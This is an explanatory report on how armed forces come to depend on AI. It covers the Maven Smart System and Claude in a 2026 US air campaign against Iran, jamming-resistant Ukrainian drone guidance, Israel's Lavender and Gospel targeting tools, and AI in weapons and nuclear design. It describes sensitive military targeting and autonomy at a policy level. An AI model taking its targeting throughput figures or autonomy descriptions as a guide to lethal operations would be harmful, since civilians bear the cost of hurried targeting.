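# Military dependence on AI that designs and runs weapons

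## What does it mean for a military to depend on AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use by armed forces of computer systems for tasks that otherwise require human perception, judgement or planning. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Frequently asked questions*, includes autonomous weapons, decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Several of these uses go back decades, but newer systems do far more of the work. They help to find targets, plan strikes, guide drones, write military software and design weapons. A force that hands over this much work may struggle to take it back.

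A military depends on a system if withdrawing it would cause a large loss of capability that the military could not replace in the time available. Applying this definition requires some knowledge of what the systems are and where militaries use them in an operation.

### Machine-learning models and language models

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values. To make a model that can tell a tank from a tractor, developers supply thousands of labelled pictures instead of writing rules, and an automatic procedure alters the values a little at a time until the outputs match the labels. The trained model can then sort pictures that were not among the examples. By contrast, early military decision-support programs, which date from the 1970s, relied on intricate decision trees that specialists built by hand, according to Wood, Robbins and colleagues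 (2026) in *Stop Saying "AI"*.

Software that learns from examples depends heavily on which examples it is given. Wood and colleagues discuss the Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile whose targeting software trained on more than 800,000 frames of target images. At cinema speed, that is less than ten hours of film, and they ask whether it is enough for a weapon that will probably kill people. Well-chosen stills differ from one another far more than neighbouring film frames do, so the comparison is a little unfair. But the concern is sound, because models tend to fail in conditions that their training examples left out, and engineers have no list of rules they could check to find where those failures will occur.

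A large language model is a machine-learning model trained to predict the next symbol in an enormous body of writing. It builds an answer by making many such predictions in sequence. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, infer that language models "always make things up" and that the result sometimes happens to match reality. That fairly describes the mechanism, but only testing can show how often the answers are right. The practical difficulty for a staff officer is that the same process produces both true and false sentences, and they read alike.

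Earlier models did one job each, such as recognising images. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey et al., 2025) contrasts them with general-purpose models such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which a buyer can adapt to many jobs. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. A military can use a single frontier model for intelligence summaries, strike planning and software maintenance, and withdrawing that model would then disrupt all three.

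### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, the details of which vary with doctrine. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published versions into four phases. Suppose the target is a bridge.

1. Commanders set a goal, such as cutting the enemy's supplies.
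2. Analysts identify the bridge as a way to do it, add it to a target list and choose a suitable weapon.
3. A crew locates the bridge and attacks it.
4. Analysts study new images to see whether the bridge is down.

In practice the phases overlap, and a bridge that still stands goes back on the list.

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or plans, leaving the formal decision to a person. Blanchard and Bruun find that militaries use it mostly in the last three phases, and in 2025 they judged its use for setting overall goals to be more an aspiration than a reality. A battle management system is broader. It shows sensor data, targets, forces and weapons in one picture and helps to assign tasks. The US military's Maven Smart System is one example.

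The US Department of Defense (DOD), in a directive quoted by Sari (2026), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it chooses and attacks targets without further human help. Such a weapon doesn't have to use machine learning. Sari gives the early example of the Phalanx, a gun system that entered service in 1980 and searches for, detects and evaluates threats by itself.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake does harm only if a person accepts its recommendation and acts on it. Automation bias, the habit of following a machine's advice even when it is wrong, weakens that human safeguard. It is not always possible to tell from the hardware which type of system is in use. Blanchard and Bruun note that the American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual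 mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it independently.

AI weapons differ in what they do when the operator does nothing. Specialists say a person is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only with their approval, and "on the loop" if it attacks unless they interrupt it. If the operator fails to respond because they are tired, overloaded or cut off by jamming, the first kind of weapon does not attack and the second does. Jamming also gives armies a reason to move from requiring approval towards autonomy. Wood and colleagues describe a module from the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones that completes an attack after the drone has lost contact with its pilot.

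### Use, reliance and dependence

A military uses an AI system when the system does some of the military's work. It relies on the system when its plans assume the system will function, even if other methods are ready. It depends on the system when those other methods would be too weak or too slow. Heavy use alone is therefore poor evidence of dependence. A headquarters might run every report through a language model and lose only an hour a day if the model disappeared.

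A military depends on an AI system for a capability if losing the system would remove a large share of that capability, and restoring it would take longer than an enemy would allow. The military might restore the capability by repairing the system, using a substitute or returning to older methods.

The enemy's part in this is easy to overlook because T may be years long in peacetime, so a dependence can grow without causing any trouble until war. L is measured from the present level of capability, but withdrawing a system does not return a force to the level it had before adopting it. If the army has since scrapped the old equipment and stopped teaching the old method, its capability falls below that earlier level.

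### A worked case: satellite navigation

Militaries depend on the Global Positioning System (GPS) in a similar way, though it involves no AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, describes the system in *GPS Alternatives* (2022). Thirty-one satellites broadcast their position and the time, ground stations control them, and receivers turn the signals into positioning, navigation and timing (PNT) data. At first only Navy vessels with large receivers could use the system. By the 1991 Gulf War the equipment was small enough to fit into vehicles, and it later shrank to a microchip that soldiers and individual munitions could carry. According to a 2016 article on the blog Strategic Study India, one US armoured brigade had over 2,500 systems that used GPS. In *US military imagines war without GPS* (2017), Watkins quotes an American colonel on a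 force structure "built around the assumption that we have GPS". The colonel is describing reliance, and whether that amounts to dependence varies with the task.

The American Excalibur is a guided artillery shell that steers by GPS, with help from an inertial unit that senses the shell's motion. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, put the shell's accuracy at better than ten metres. Russian forces in Ukraine interfered with the GPS signal. According to Kyiv Post, jamming drowns the signal in noise, while spoofing supplies a false one, so that the shell miscalculates its position and drifts off course. In data that Ukrainian researchers collected on nearly 3,000 Excalibur rounds, the share of confirmed hits fell from 55% in January 2023 to 7% in July, as Online.UA reported in *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*.

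On those figures L is about 87%. A battery that had needed roughly two shells for each confirmed hit now needed about fourteen. The numbers are rough because they leave out unconfirmed hits and because other conditions at the front also changed over those months. But the Ukrainian military stopped using the affected weapons, two artillery commanders said in a report carried by The Japan Times (2024). The shell's inertial unit did not prevent the loss of accuracy, so having a backup is little evidence that a weapon will work when its main system fails.

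Restoring the capability is slow. The main American remedy is M-code, a stronger and better encrypted military signal. The first satellite able to broadcast it was launched in 2005, but in 2024 GAO found that delays in ground systems and receivers still prevented widespread use. In October 2026 the trade publication SatNews reported in *GAO Report Finds Full Deployment of Secure Military GPS Receivers Delayed* (2026) that full deployment had slipped to 2049 or later. *GAO Dings DOD on PNT Leadership... Again* (2026), from the advocacy group the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, summarised the same GAO review as showing only marginal progress in many areas. A fix for one type of shell could come much sooner than a fix for the whole force, but the Russian side needed only about six months to remove most of the shell's value. R is far longer than T, and precise artillery fire meets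 the test.

It is not met everywhere. A story by the same news agency in The Citizen's *US military imagines war without GPS* tells how the US Army brought back training with paper maps and how the Navy taught sailors to steer by the stars with sextants. Army operations centres also kept map boards showing where each unit was. If satellite tracking fails, a headquarters with such a board loses some speed and detail, but it still has a usable picture. GAO also lists substitutes for the satellite signal that the Pentagon has under research:

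| Source of position | Accuracy | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Images of landmarks and terrain | 10 metres | Cloud; needs recognisable landmarks |
| Stars and satellites in view | 50 metres | Cloud |
| Earth's magnetic field | 100 metres | Needs magnetic maps; electrical noise from the vehicle |
| Very-low-frequency radio | 500 metres | Limited network; needs correction for the upper atmosphere |

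GAO notes that a position error of 500 metres is tolerable for a ship on the open sea, but the same error would make a shell aimed at a single gun useless. An aircraft carrier also has room and power for bulky instruments that a soldier on foot could not carry. These differences are a reason for some caution about sweeping claims, such as the argument in War Room, a US Army War College publication, that the American military will not be competitive against a near-equal enemy without a fundamental shift away from GPS. The Ukrainian evidence supports that claim for one class of weapon, but judging a whole force requires running the test task by task.

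GAO adds that a single source of navigation data becomes a more attractive target as reliance on it grows. L and T are therefore linked, because an enemy will put more effort into causing the loss at a bad moment when the force has more to lose.

### Five kinds of dependence

With AI the same test applies to several different things that a force or a country might be unable to do without:

- Operational dependence exists when forces in the field can no longer find targets, coordinate attacks or defend themselves at the necessary pace without the system.
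- Design dependence exists when engineers can no longer develop, modify or check weapons and military software in time without AI to do part of the work.
- Skill dependence exists when the older method is still available on paper, but the people who would have to carry it out are too unpractised to do so.
- Supplier dependence exists when a force needs a particular company or group of engineers to keep the system running, and cannot replace them in time.
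- Societal dependence exists when a whole country has come to rely on machines for its defence and has no other adequate means of protecting itself.

Dependence on a supplier and loss of human skill can occur separately. A navy with excellent navigators may still depend on one firm for its software, and an army that owns all its software may have nobody left who can plan a strike without it.

### Fuel, radio and AI

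Dependence is not in itself a fault. A tank brigade cannot move without fuel, and a modern army could hardly coordinate an attack without radio. Armies accept these dependences because the gain is enormous, and they manage them with stockpiles, several suppliers, spare radios and drills. An army that refused to depend on any tool would be very weak. The question about AI is whether the same precautions would work.

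One reason for doubt is that AI systems, as Blanchard and Bruun warn, can fail in ways their users barely perceive, sometimes until significant harm has occurred. By contrast, when a tank runs out of fuel, it stops and its crew know why. A force could keep using an AI system after it had lost its value, so R would not even begin to run. Spoofed satellite navigation already poses a somewhat similar problem.

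Unlike fuel or radio, AI can also take over judgement. A driver who runs out of diesel still knows how to drive, but analysts who have spent years approving targets recommended by AI may have lost the ability to notice a bad recommendation. Wood and colleagues worry that such systems let people hand off the decision about who may live or die.

Private companies build the leading general-purpose AI models, whereas the US Space Force operates GPS. Mishra and colleagues conclude that national security increasingly depends on these companies' innovation, ethical standards and business decisions. AI models are also harder to stockpile or replace than diesel, which a military can store and buy from another refinery. A stored copy of a model would keep working but fall behind as the enemy adapted, and a rival company's model gives different outputs and needs new testing.

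AI may in one respect be an easier dependence to escape than GPS. Secure GPS needs new receivers in thousands of vehicles, ships and munitions, while a military can download a replacement model in an afternoon. But how soon the new model could do the old one's work depends on how closely the surrounding software, procedures and people are adapted to the old one.

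## What do AI systems do in war today?

The best-documented military AI system is the Maven Smart System, which American forces used throughout their 2026 air campaign against Iran. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 only to search drone video for objects that deserved an analyst's attention. American drones were filming far more than anyone could watch. According to an account in Breaking Defense (2024), teams of seven working every day of the week got through about 15% of the footage and threw the rest away. Today's system handles almost every step from the first image of a target to the assessment of a strike.

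### How a target passes through Maven

If a satellite photographs a missile launcher beside a desert road, the photograph enters Maven alongside drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Maven also takes in social media posts and readiness reports from friendly units (Breaking Defense, 2025).

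A computer-vision model, a machine-learning model trained on images, then searches the photograph. When it detects the launcher, a yellow box appears around the vehicle on an analyst's screen, and the analyst confirms or corrects the label. Project staff needed years to make this useful. In an early trial in Somalia, the software judged each frame of video separately, so the boxes flickered on and off. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the project, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the analysts found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software. After some adjustment, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no analyst had spotted.

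*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) reports that the project's models performed poorly with tanks and snow when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that American staff pressed technology companies to retrain them overnight.

The next step is fusion, in which Maven puts the launcher on a digital map with whatever else the military has recorded about that spot, such as a radio signal from an hour earlier. Analysts used to do this by hand, sometimes with printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, said they spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that the best computer vision was worthless to analysts who had to swivel between eight disconnected screens. Cameron Stanley heads the Pentagon's AI office, which the department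 renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Newsroom America. A good part of Maven's value therefore comes from ordinary data engineering, which would still work if the military lost any one AI model.

An analyst can now nominate the launcher as a target. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the staff work around this step. Intelligence officers keep a database of thousands of possible targets and "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A specialist called a weaponeer chooses a munition for each target, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders for individual units. Maven shortens several of these stages. For the launcher, it ranks the aircraft and other weapons within reach, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike.

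The request then goes up the chain of command in the same software. Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target, according to Defense One, so Maven counts as a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. After the strike, analysts watch the site through the same sensors and store their damage assessment in Maven. The system can also review damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

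### What the language models do

The main functions just described all predate Maven's language models. Palantir, the company that builds Maven, announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's language model, Claude, onto classified networks. Users reach Claude through a Palantir software layer that lets them ask questions in plain English. They can query uploaded documents, look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections, or ask for possible courses of action. CSIS also describes a tool for building small programs without writing code, and a policy library that helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies. A source familiar with the military's use of Claude told CBS News that it was mainly used to sift and summarise intelligence reports.

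Published accounts disagree on whether Claude helps to choose targets. Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that CENTCOM used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets, and Klare describes the combined system as ranking targets by strategic importance. According to Defense One, Claude makes no direct targeting recommendations and mainly helps the other modules work together. Manson's account falls between these, reporting that the language models do not find targets in the imagery but speed up the work that leads to a decision.

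Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as choosing a target. Summarising reports and sorting a long list is not the same as choosing one, but the order will influence an officer who reads the list from the top. There is too little public information to establish how much of this Claude did, since the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples from the Iran war for *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

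### Users, staff and targets per day

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, according to CSIS. A senior Pentagon official put the number at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Stanley has spoken of extending such tools to the Pentagon's three million people.

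During the Iran campaign, classified use rose by 89% from one month to the next. Daily use peaked at about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. According to Breaking Defense, a heavy individual user goes through up to 250,000 tokens a day, so the peak matched the daily use of about 80,000 such people.

Maven has displaced other tools that staff might otherwise have gone back to, which matters more for dependence. Stanley said in March 2026 that staff had previously needed eight or nine systems to go from finding a target to striking it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes a September figure of "six, eight, ten". Maven has also spread to logistics, force readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026).

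*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the military, on how AI has sped up target processing. According to the official, staff could once process fewer than 100 targets a day, computer vision raised that to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. CSIS found the same tenfold and fivefold gains in Manson's book, which attributes them to an anonymous official of the same agency. The figures are widely repeated, but they may all come from one person's estimate.

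*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that about 20 people using Maven could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. Probasco's team studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The team interviewed participants and watched the operators and developers at work.

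This result came from exercises in which units fired at practice targets, and Probasco does not publish the measurements behind it. Tech Brew later applied the ratio to the Iran war, which goes beyond the original evidence. The count of 20 also leaves out the people who kept the software working, because some of the labour had moved from the headquarters to the suppliers. At least 21 companies helped develop the software, and when changing weather degraded an algorithm, the soldiers asked the developers to improve it.

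### The air campaign against Iran

The United States began striking Iran on 28 February 2026 in Operation Epic Fury. It hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Klare cites a White House count that includes over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had cut targeting time "from days into seconds", and the time to synchronise targeting across the region from weeks to hours.

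AI's contribution to this is harder to determine. Manson told Hendrix that the thousand targets of the first day didn't have to be the result of AI, although CENTCOM has confirmed that AI tools sped up the work. Staff can prepare a target list before a war starts, and the opening day probably drew heavily on one. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's total and about 7% of the 5,000 that staff could supposedly process. Something other than targeting speed must have limited most of the campaign, perhaps the supply of aircraft and munitions, or of targets worth hitting.

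CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, described the opening as nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq. If Cooper is right, the American military could already launch an attack about half as large without Maven, using far more staff. The tenfold figure makes more sense as a measure of how many new targets analysts can process in a day.

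On the first day a US cruise missile also struck a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to the military base next door and was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change and the school became a target. Defense One takes this as a sign that the military was choosing targets faster than its staff could check the data. Officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology, and Klare considers the role of AI unclear.

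Both explanations could be true. The mistake in the records was years old and could have misled a slower staff too. But a faster process doesn't correct such a mistake, and it gives people less time to notice it.

The speed did not bring strategic success either. Steckler judges that the bombing struggled to produce favourable results, and compares it with Vietnam, where the number of sorties and bombs was a notoriously poor measure of progress. Shashank Joshi of The Economist, quoted in Defense One, saw "operational excellence" but no causal mechanism linking the targets to the war's aims. Maven can help an officer find and hit a launcher, but someone still has to work out whether destroying launchers will make the Iranian government do what the US government wants.

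Stanley said the war had shown that the department needed better information about its own munitions, and asked in September whether its supply chains could sustain such a conflict for months or years.

### Drones in Ukraine

AI has a narrower role on the Ukrainian front. Russia and Ukraine each build millions of drones a year, and drones cause about 70% of deaths and injuries in the war, according to *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Battlefield Operations?* (Kirichenko, 2025). Most are first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. The radio link is their weak point, because jamming can cut it during the final approach.

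Terminal guidance is meant to cover that last stretch. The pilot flies the drone towards the enemy and selects a target on the video. If the link then fails, the software keeps the target in the camera's view and steers the drone towards it. The TAF Drones module works this way, and a rival Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, supplies guidance modules for about $300 per drone. Steckler cites a March 2025 CSIS report which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit uses fewer than two drones for each one that arrives, down from between five and ten.

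A drone that reaches its target does not always destroy it, and Steckler adds that the precision of these strikes remains low. Small drones can carry only modest computers, and the best object-detection models that run on such hardware perform about 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Drones also still have trouble telling a working vehicle from a wreck. Every unmanned system in the war needs at least one human pilot, and many need a crew. Developers are working on swarms, in which several drones coordinate, but in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law called the state of swarming "overstated".

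Manson reports that automatic target recognition has not succeeded aboard US drones either, despite a large effort to train models on images of Chinese warships. The models could sometimes recognise a destroyer, but fitting them to many different aircraft proved very difficult. Maven's computer vision works under easier conditions, because it runs on large computers and an analyst checks the result.

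### Lavender and the Gospel

Before the Iran campaign, Israel used AI to produce targets in Gaza. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender identifies people as targets. A former Israeli military chief of staff said that one system, which press reports identify as the Gospel, could generate around 100 targets a day. According to Tech Brew, the earlier figure was about 50 a year.

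The Israeli magazine +972 revealed Lavender in an investigation published in April 2024. Intelligence officers told the magazine that the software rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that it had marked up to 37,000 people. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, although the army knew that roughly one in ten marks was wrong.

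The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, denied using AI to identify terrorists, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The two sides disagree more about how officers used the software's output than about what it computes. Officers could use a database of intelligence on suspected fighters as a starting point for an investigation, or as a list of people to kill. The army's written rules required analysts to check every name, but analysts could have met that requirement with very hurried checks. The officers' testimony is anonymous but specific, and it is evidence of what some of them did under pressure.

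### China

Much less is publicly known about China's military AI. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon, and its armed forces have bought and tested AI for many of the same purposes as American forces. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its systems have no combat record to compare with those of Maven or the Ukrainian drones.

Steckler cites reports that China trains soldiers for "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data, exploiting weaknesses in algorithms and striking data infrastructure. Stanley told Congress that Iran targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles early in the war.

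### Which of these could a military give up?

The test for dependence has three parts: the share of a capability that would disappear with the system (L), the time needed to restore it (R), and the time the enemy would allow (T).

If the official's throughput figures for Maven are right, CENTCOM's staff could still have processed about 1,000 targets a day after losing only Claude, roughly three times as many as the campaign struck on an average day. L would have been close to zero for strikes, although analysts would have had to read more reports themselves. *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), a Washington Post report carried in The News International, described Claude as a tool the Pentagon could find difficult to give up, and this estimate counts against that view. The American order to remove Claude, issued the same year, tested in practice how difficult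 it was.

Losing all of Maven would be far more serious. Staff would be back to fewer than 100 targets a day, and once they had used up the prepared list, the rate of strikes would fall by about 70% or more. Restoring it by hand would require something like the 2,000-person cell of 2003, which would almost certainly take months to recruit and train. Against Iran, the United States could have accepted a slower campaign, though this would have given Iranian forces time to recover. A slower campaign would be more dangerous in a war over Taiwan. According to Manson, the American commander in the Pacific hopes that drones and other weapons could hold off an invasion for about a month, in which case R would be longer than T. The platform as a whole probably meets the test in a major war, but on these figures Claude alone does not.

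If the share of Ukrainian drones reaching their targets under heavy jamming fell from about 75% to about 15%, L would be 80%. T is short because the fighting is constant. But R may also be short, because both armies already fly drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect, and pilots still have the skill to steer them. Units without enough cable would suffer badly for a while. Ukraine's dependence on drones is much clearer than its dependence on the AI inside them.

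For Israel, the answer depends on which capability one measures. A drop from 100 targets a day to 50 a year would remove more than 99% of the output, and no human staff could quickly make up the loss. But the length of a target list is poor evidence of whether Israel would be much less able to defend itself. For China, outsiders have no reliable figure for what any one system contributes, so they cannot estimate even L.

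## How far does AI design weapons, and can people still check the designs?

Some AI models help design the physical parts of weapons, and others write the software that weapons and command systems run on. A military that loses a design tool keeps the weapons it has already built, so it may not notice that it depended on the tool until it has to repair or modify a weapon or find out why one failed.

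### How a model designs a part

Suppose engineers need a light bracket to hold a camera under a drone.

1. The engineers write down the requirements, such as the camera's weight, the vibration in flight and the space available.
2. A model proposes thousands of shapes.
3. A second model estimates how far each shape would bend. It learned from earlier simulations, so it approximates the physics without solving the equations.
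4. Conventional simulation software solves the equations in full for the best few shapes.
5. A workshop makes the winning bracket, and technicians shake and load it until they trust it or it breaks.

The fast approximation makes the search practical. If a full simulation takes an hour, simulating 10,000 shapes would take one computer more than a year. An approximation that takes a hundredth of a second per shape can evaluate all 10,000 in under two minutes, and the computer can then run full simulations of the best twenty within a day.

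The approximation is least reliable for shapes unlike those it was trained on, and a search for the highest score tends to find shapes that it overrates. Engineers therefore still need the full simulation and the physical test. They also still write the requirements, and an omission can ruin the design. If they leave out that the drone lands on its belly, the search may produce a bracket that scores well but breaks on the first landing.

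### Structures, ships and nuclear laboratories

The American manufacturer Divergent says that its software designs load-bearing structures for cars, aircraft and missiles, which the company then prints in metal. In China, engineers at a naval design institute reported in 2023 that an AI program had laid out a warship's electrical system in about a day, and that the same work took human designers nearly a year. DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, has funded the Symbiotic Design for Cyber-Physical Systems programme, in which engineers and AI tools work together to design vehicles such as drones. Engineers can check structures and wiring plans like these with ordinary simulations and tests.

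In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory where scientists built the first atomic bomb. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that the briefcases held the adjustable values of o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Staff installed it on Venado, a supercomputer that Los Alamos shares with the two other main nuclear laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that o3 was running on a classified network, and listed the study of ageing plutonium among Venado's uses. The head of the agency that oversees the nuclear stockpile said the agency was using its computing power to support AI in analysing diagnostic data and optimising the design of experiments.

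Neither account describes a weapon that the model designed. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's AI office for national security, told Vox that AI might help find an explosive that is safer to drop or components that are cheaper to make, but presented these as research questions. People at the laboratories still choose the problems and judge the answers. They use the model from their desktop computers, much like any chatbot.

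Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it". "Dependent" is probably too strong by the definition used here, because the laboratory maintained its weapons without o3 until 2025, and the people who did that work still knew how to do it a year later. Wide use is also weak evidence of dependence. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* reports that more than 10,000 people have used the laboratory's own chatbot at least once, but they may use it to design components or may have used it only once, to shorten an email.

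OpenAI also keeps some say in the work. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, it promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, with advice from its researchers who hold security clearances.

### AI that writes military software

A programmer using a coding agent describes the program in ordinary language. The agent writes the code, runs it, reads the error messages and tries again. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was widely used inside the Pentagon by early 2026, according to a Reuters report in Air Force Times. Two people familiar with the Maven Smart System said it uses many prompts and workflows that developers built with Claude Code. A workflow here is a series of automated tasks, such as searching a large body of data and passing on the results.

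Claude therefore helped write some of Maven, as well as answering users' questions. AI-written code normally keeps running after the AI is removed. Prompts carry over less well to a new model, because developers adjust their wording to suit a particular one. One of the sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven to replace Claude.

Gavran (2026) argues in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that coding agents leave gaps in people's understanding of their own programs. Programmers who write a function by hand usually remember why it handles an odd case in an unusual way, but those who only accepted an agent's code may never have noticed the case.

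But AI can also make old software easier to maintain. Los Alamos National Laboratory has described using AI to translate programs from Fortran, which dates from the 1950s, into C++, which is more widely taught. When few people can still read the original program, a translation that new staff can read reduces dependence on those few, provided somebody checks it against the original.

### When nobody holds the reasons for a design

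Existing weapons keep working without the software that helped design them, so T, the time an enemy would allow for recovery, is usually longer for a design tool than for a system in use. T shrinks when the enemy finds a countermeasure, as Russian forces did against the Excalibur shell, and the force using the weapon then needs engineers who can change it quickly.

To change a design safely, engineers need to know the reasons for it. Suppose a human designer made one rib of a wing unusually thick because an earlier version had cracked there. Years later, a colleague who wants to save weight can read the file or call the designer. But if a search program made the rib thick, the only reason on record may be that this shape scored best out of 10,000. The colleague might have to run the search again with the same software, training data and list of requirements. If the supplier has withdrawn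 the software or the list is lost, the colleague has no safe way to alter the wing.

A fault can be even harder to find when the weapon itself contains a learned model, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining may fix one problem and create another. In Steckler's example, developers trained self-driving cars on crash data, and the cars then swerved so aggressively that they crashed more.

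The argument is easy to overstate, however. An engineer can thin the rib in a simulation, see where the stress goes, and work out why the rib was that thick, even if nobody recorded the reason. The reasons for human designs also get lost when designers retire, die or keep poor notes. AI makes the problem worse mainly because it lets a few engineers approve far more designs than they could have thought through.

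### Is this any different from computer-aided design?

Engineers have long relied on calculations that they cannot redo by hand. In 1943 Los Alamos held a contest between IBM punched-card machines and people with desk calculators. The physicist Herbert Anderson, quoted by Vox, recalled that the people kept up for two days, then tired and fell behind. No aircraft company today could repeat its stress calculations by hand, and few people regard that as a loss of control over aircraft.

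Relying on computers to design jets still meets the test for dependence. Without computers, a manufacturer would lose most of its ability to design a modern jet and could not recover it in time for a war. The dependence is tolerable because the equations are public and several companies sell programs that solve them. An engineer can run the same wing through two programs and compare the results, or work out a simple beam by hand to check a program's answer.

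AI design keeps this protection as long as engineers run the best candidates through conventional simulation, since the final numbers then come from the same equations as before. Older software mostly left the choice of what to build to people. A conventional program calculates whether a given wing will hold, but an engineer has to propose the wing and usually has a reason for it. The comparison with older software is therefore largely reassuring about calculation, but much less so about losing the reasons behind a design, or about code, where no standard equations determine what a program should do.

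### Checking a design by testing it

The main reply to the worry about losing the reasons behind a design is that people can check the design without understanding it. For example, a technician can test a bracket by hanging weights from it without knowing who or what designed it. Such tests work well on simple structures because strength tends to vary gradually. A bracket that holds ten times the expected load will almost certainly hold the expected load.

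Whole weapons are harder to test, because each trial may destroy an expensive item. If a missile fails with probability p, the chance that n firings all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A missile that fails one time in ten would pass thirty firings only about 4% of the time, so thirty successes are good evidence against a failure rate that high. But a missile that fails one time in fifty would pass all thirty more often than not. These figures hold only if the test range resembles the war, with the same weather, jamming and enemy tricks.

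A full test is not available for nuclear weapons. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992 and none since. Vox reports that the results now serve as training data for AI, and that simulations on Venado help to show whether weapons would still work. Grider says that in these simulations staff can take a weapon, "give it the disease that we want" and blow it up a thousand different ways. The old tests are a firm check on designs close to the ones that were exploded. The further a new design departs from those, the more its approval depends on a simulation that nobody can compare with a real explosion.

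There is also pressure to hurry. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* that the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile is accelerating design and production through a new rapid capabilities programme. If AI shortens the design of a weapon from years to weeks while testing takes as long as before, testing will look like the obstacle. Steckler warns that deep cuts to the Pentagon's testing capacity could endanger soldiers, and recommends investing in better places to test.

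Software is harder to test than brackets because its behaviour doesn't change gradually. A single changed character in a message can send a program down a path that was never tested. In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas argued that nobody could adequately test missile-defence software before a battle.

### Checking software by proof

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program. Engineers first write an exact statement of what the program must do, called a specification, and a mathematical model of the computer that runs the program. They then prove that the program meets the specification on that computer. A small checking program, the kernel of a proof assistant such as Rocq or Lean, confirms each step, so nobody has to read the proof.

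Mathematics offers an extreme example. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote a proof of 13 million lines in 11 days. A reader who trusts the proof-checking software needs to understand only the theorem's one-line statement, that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

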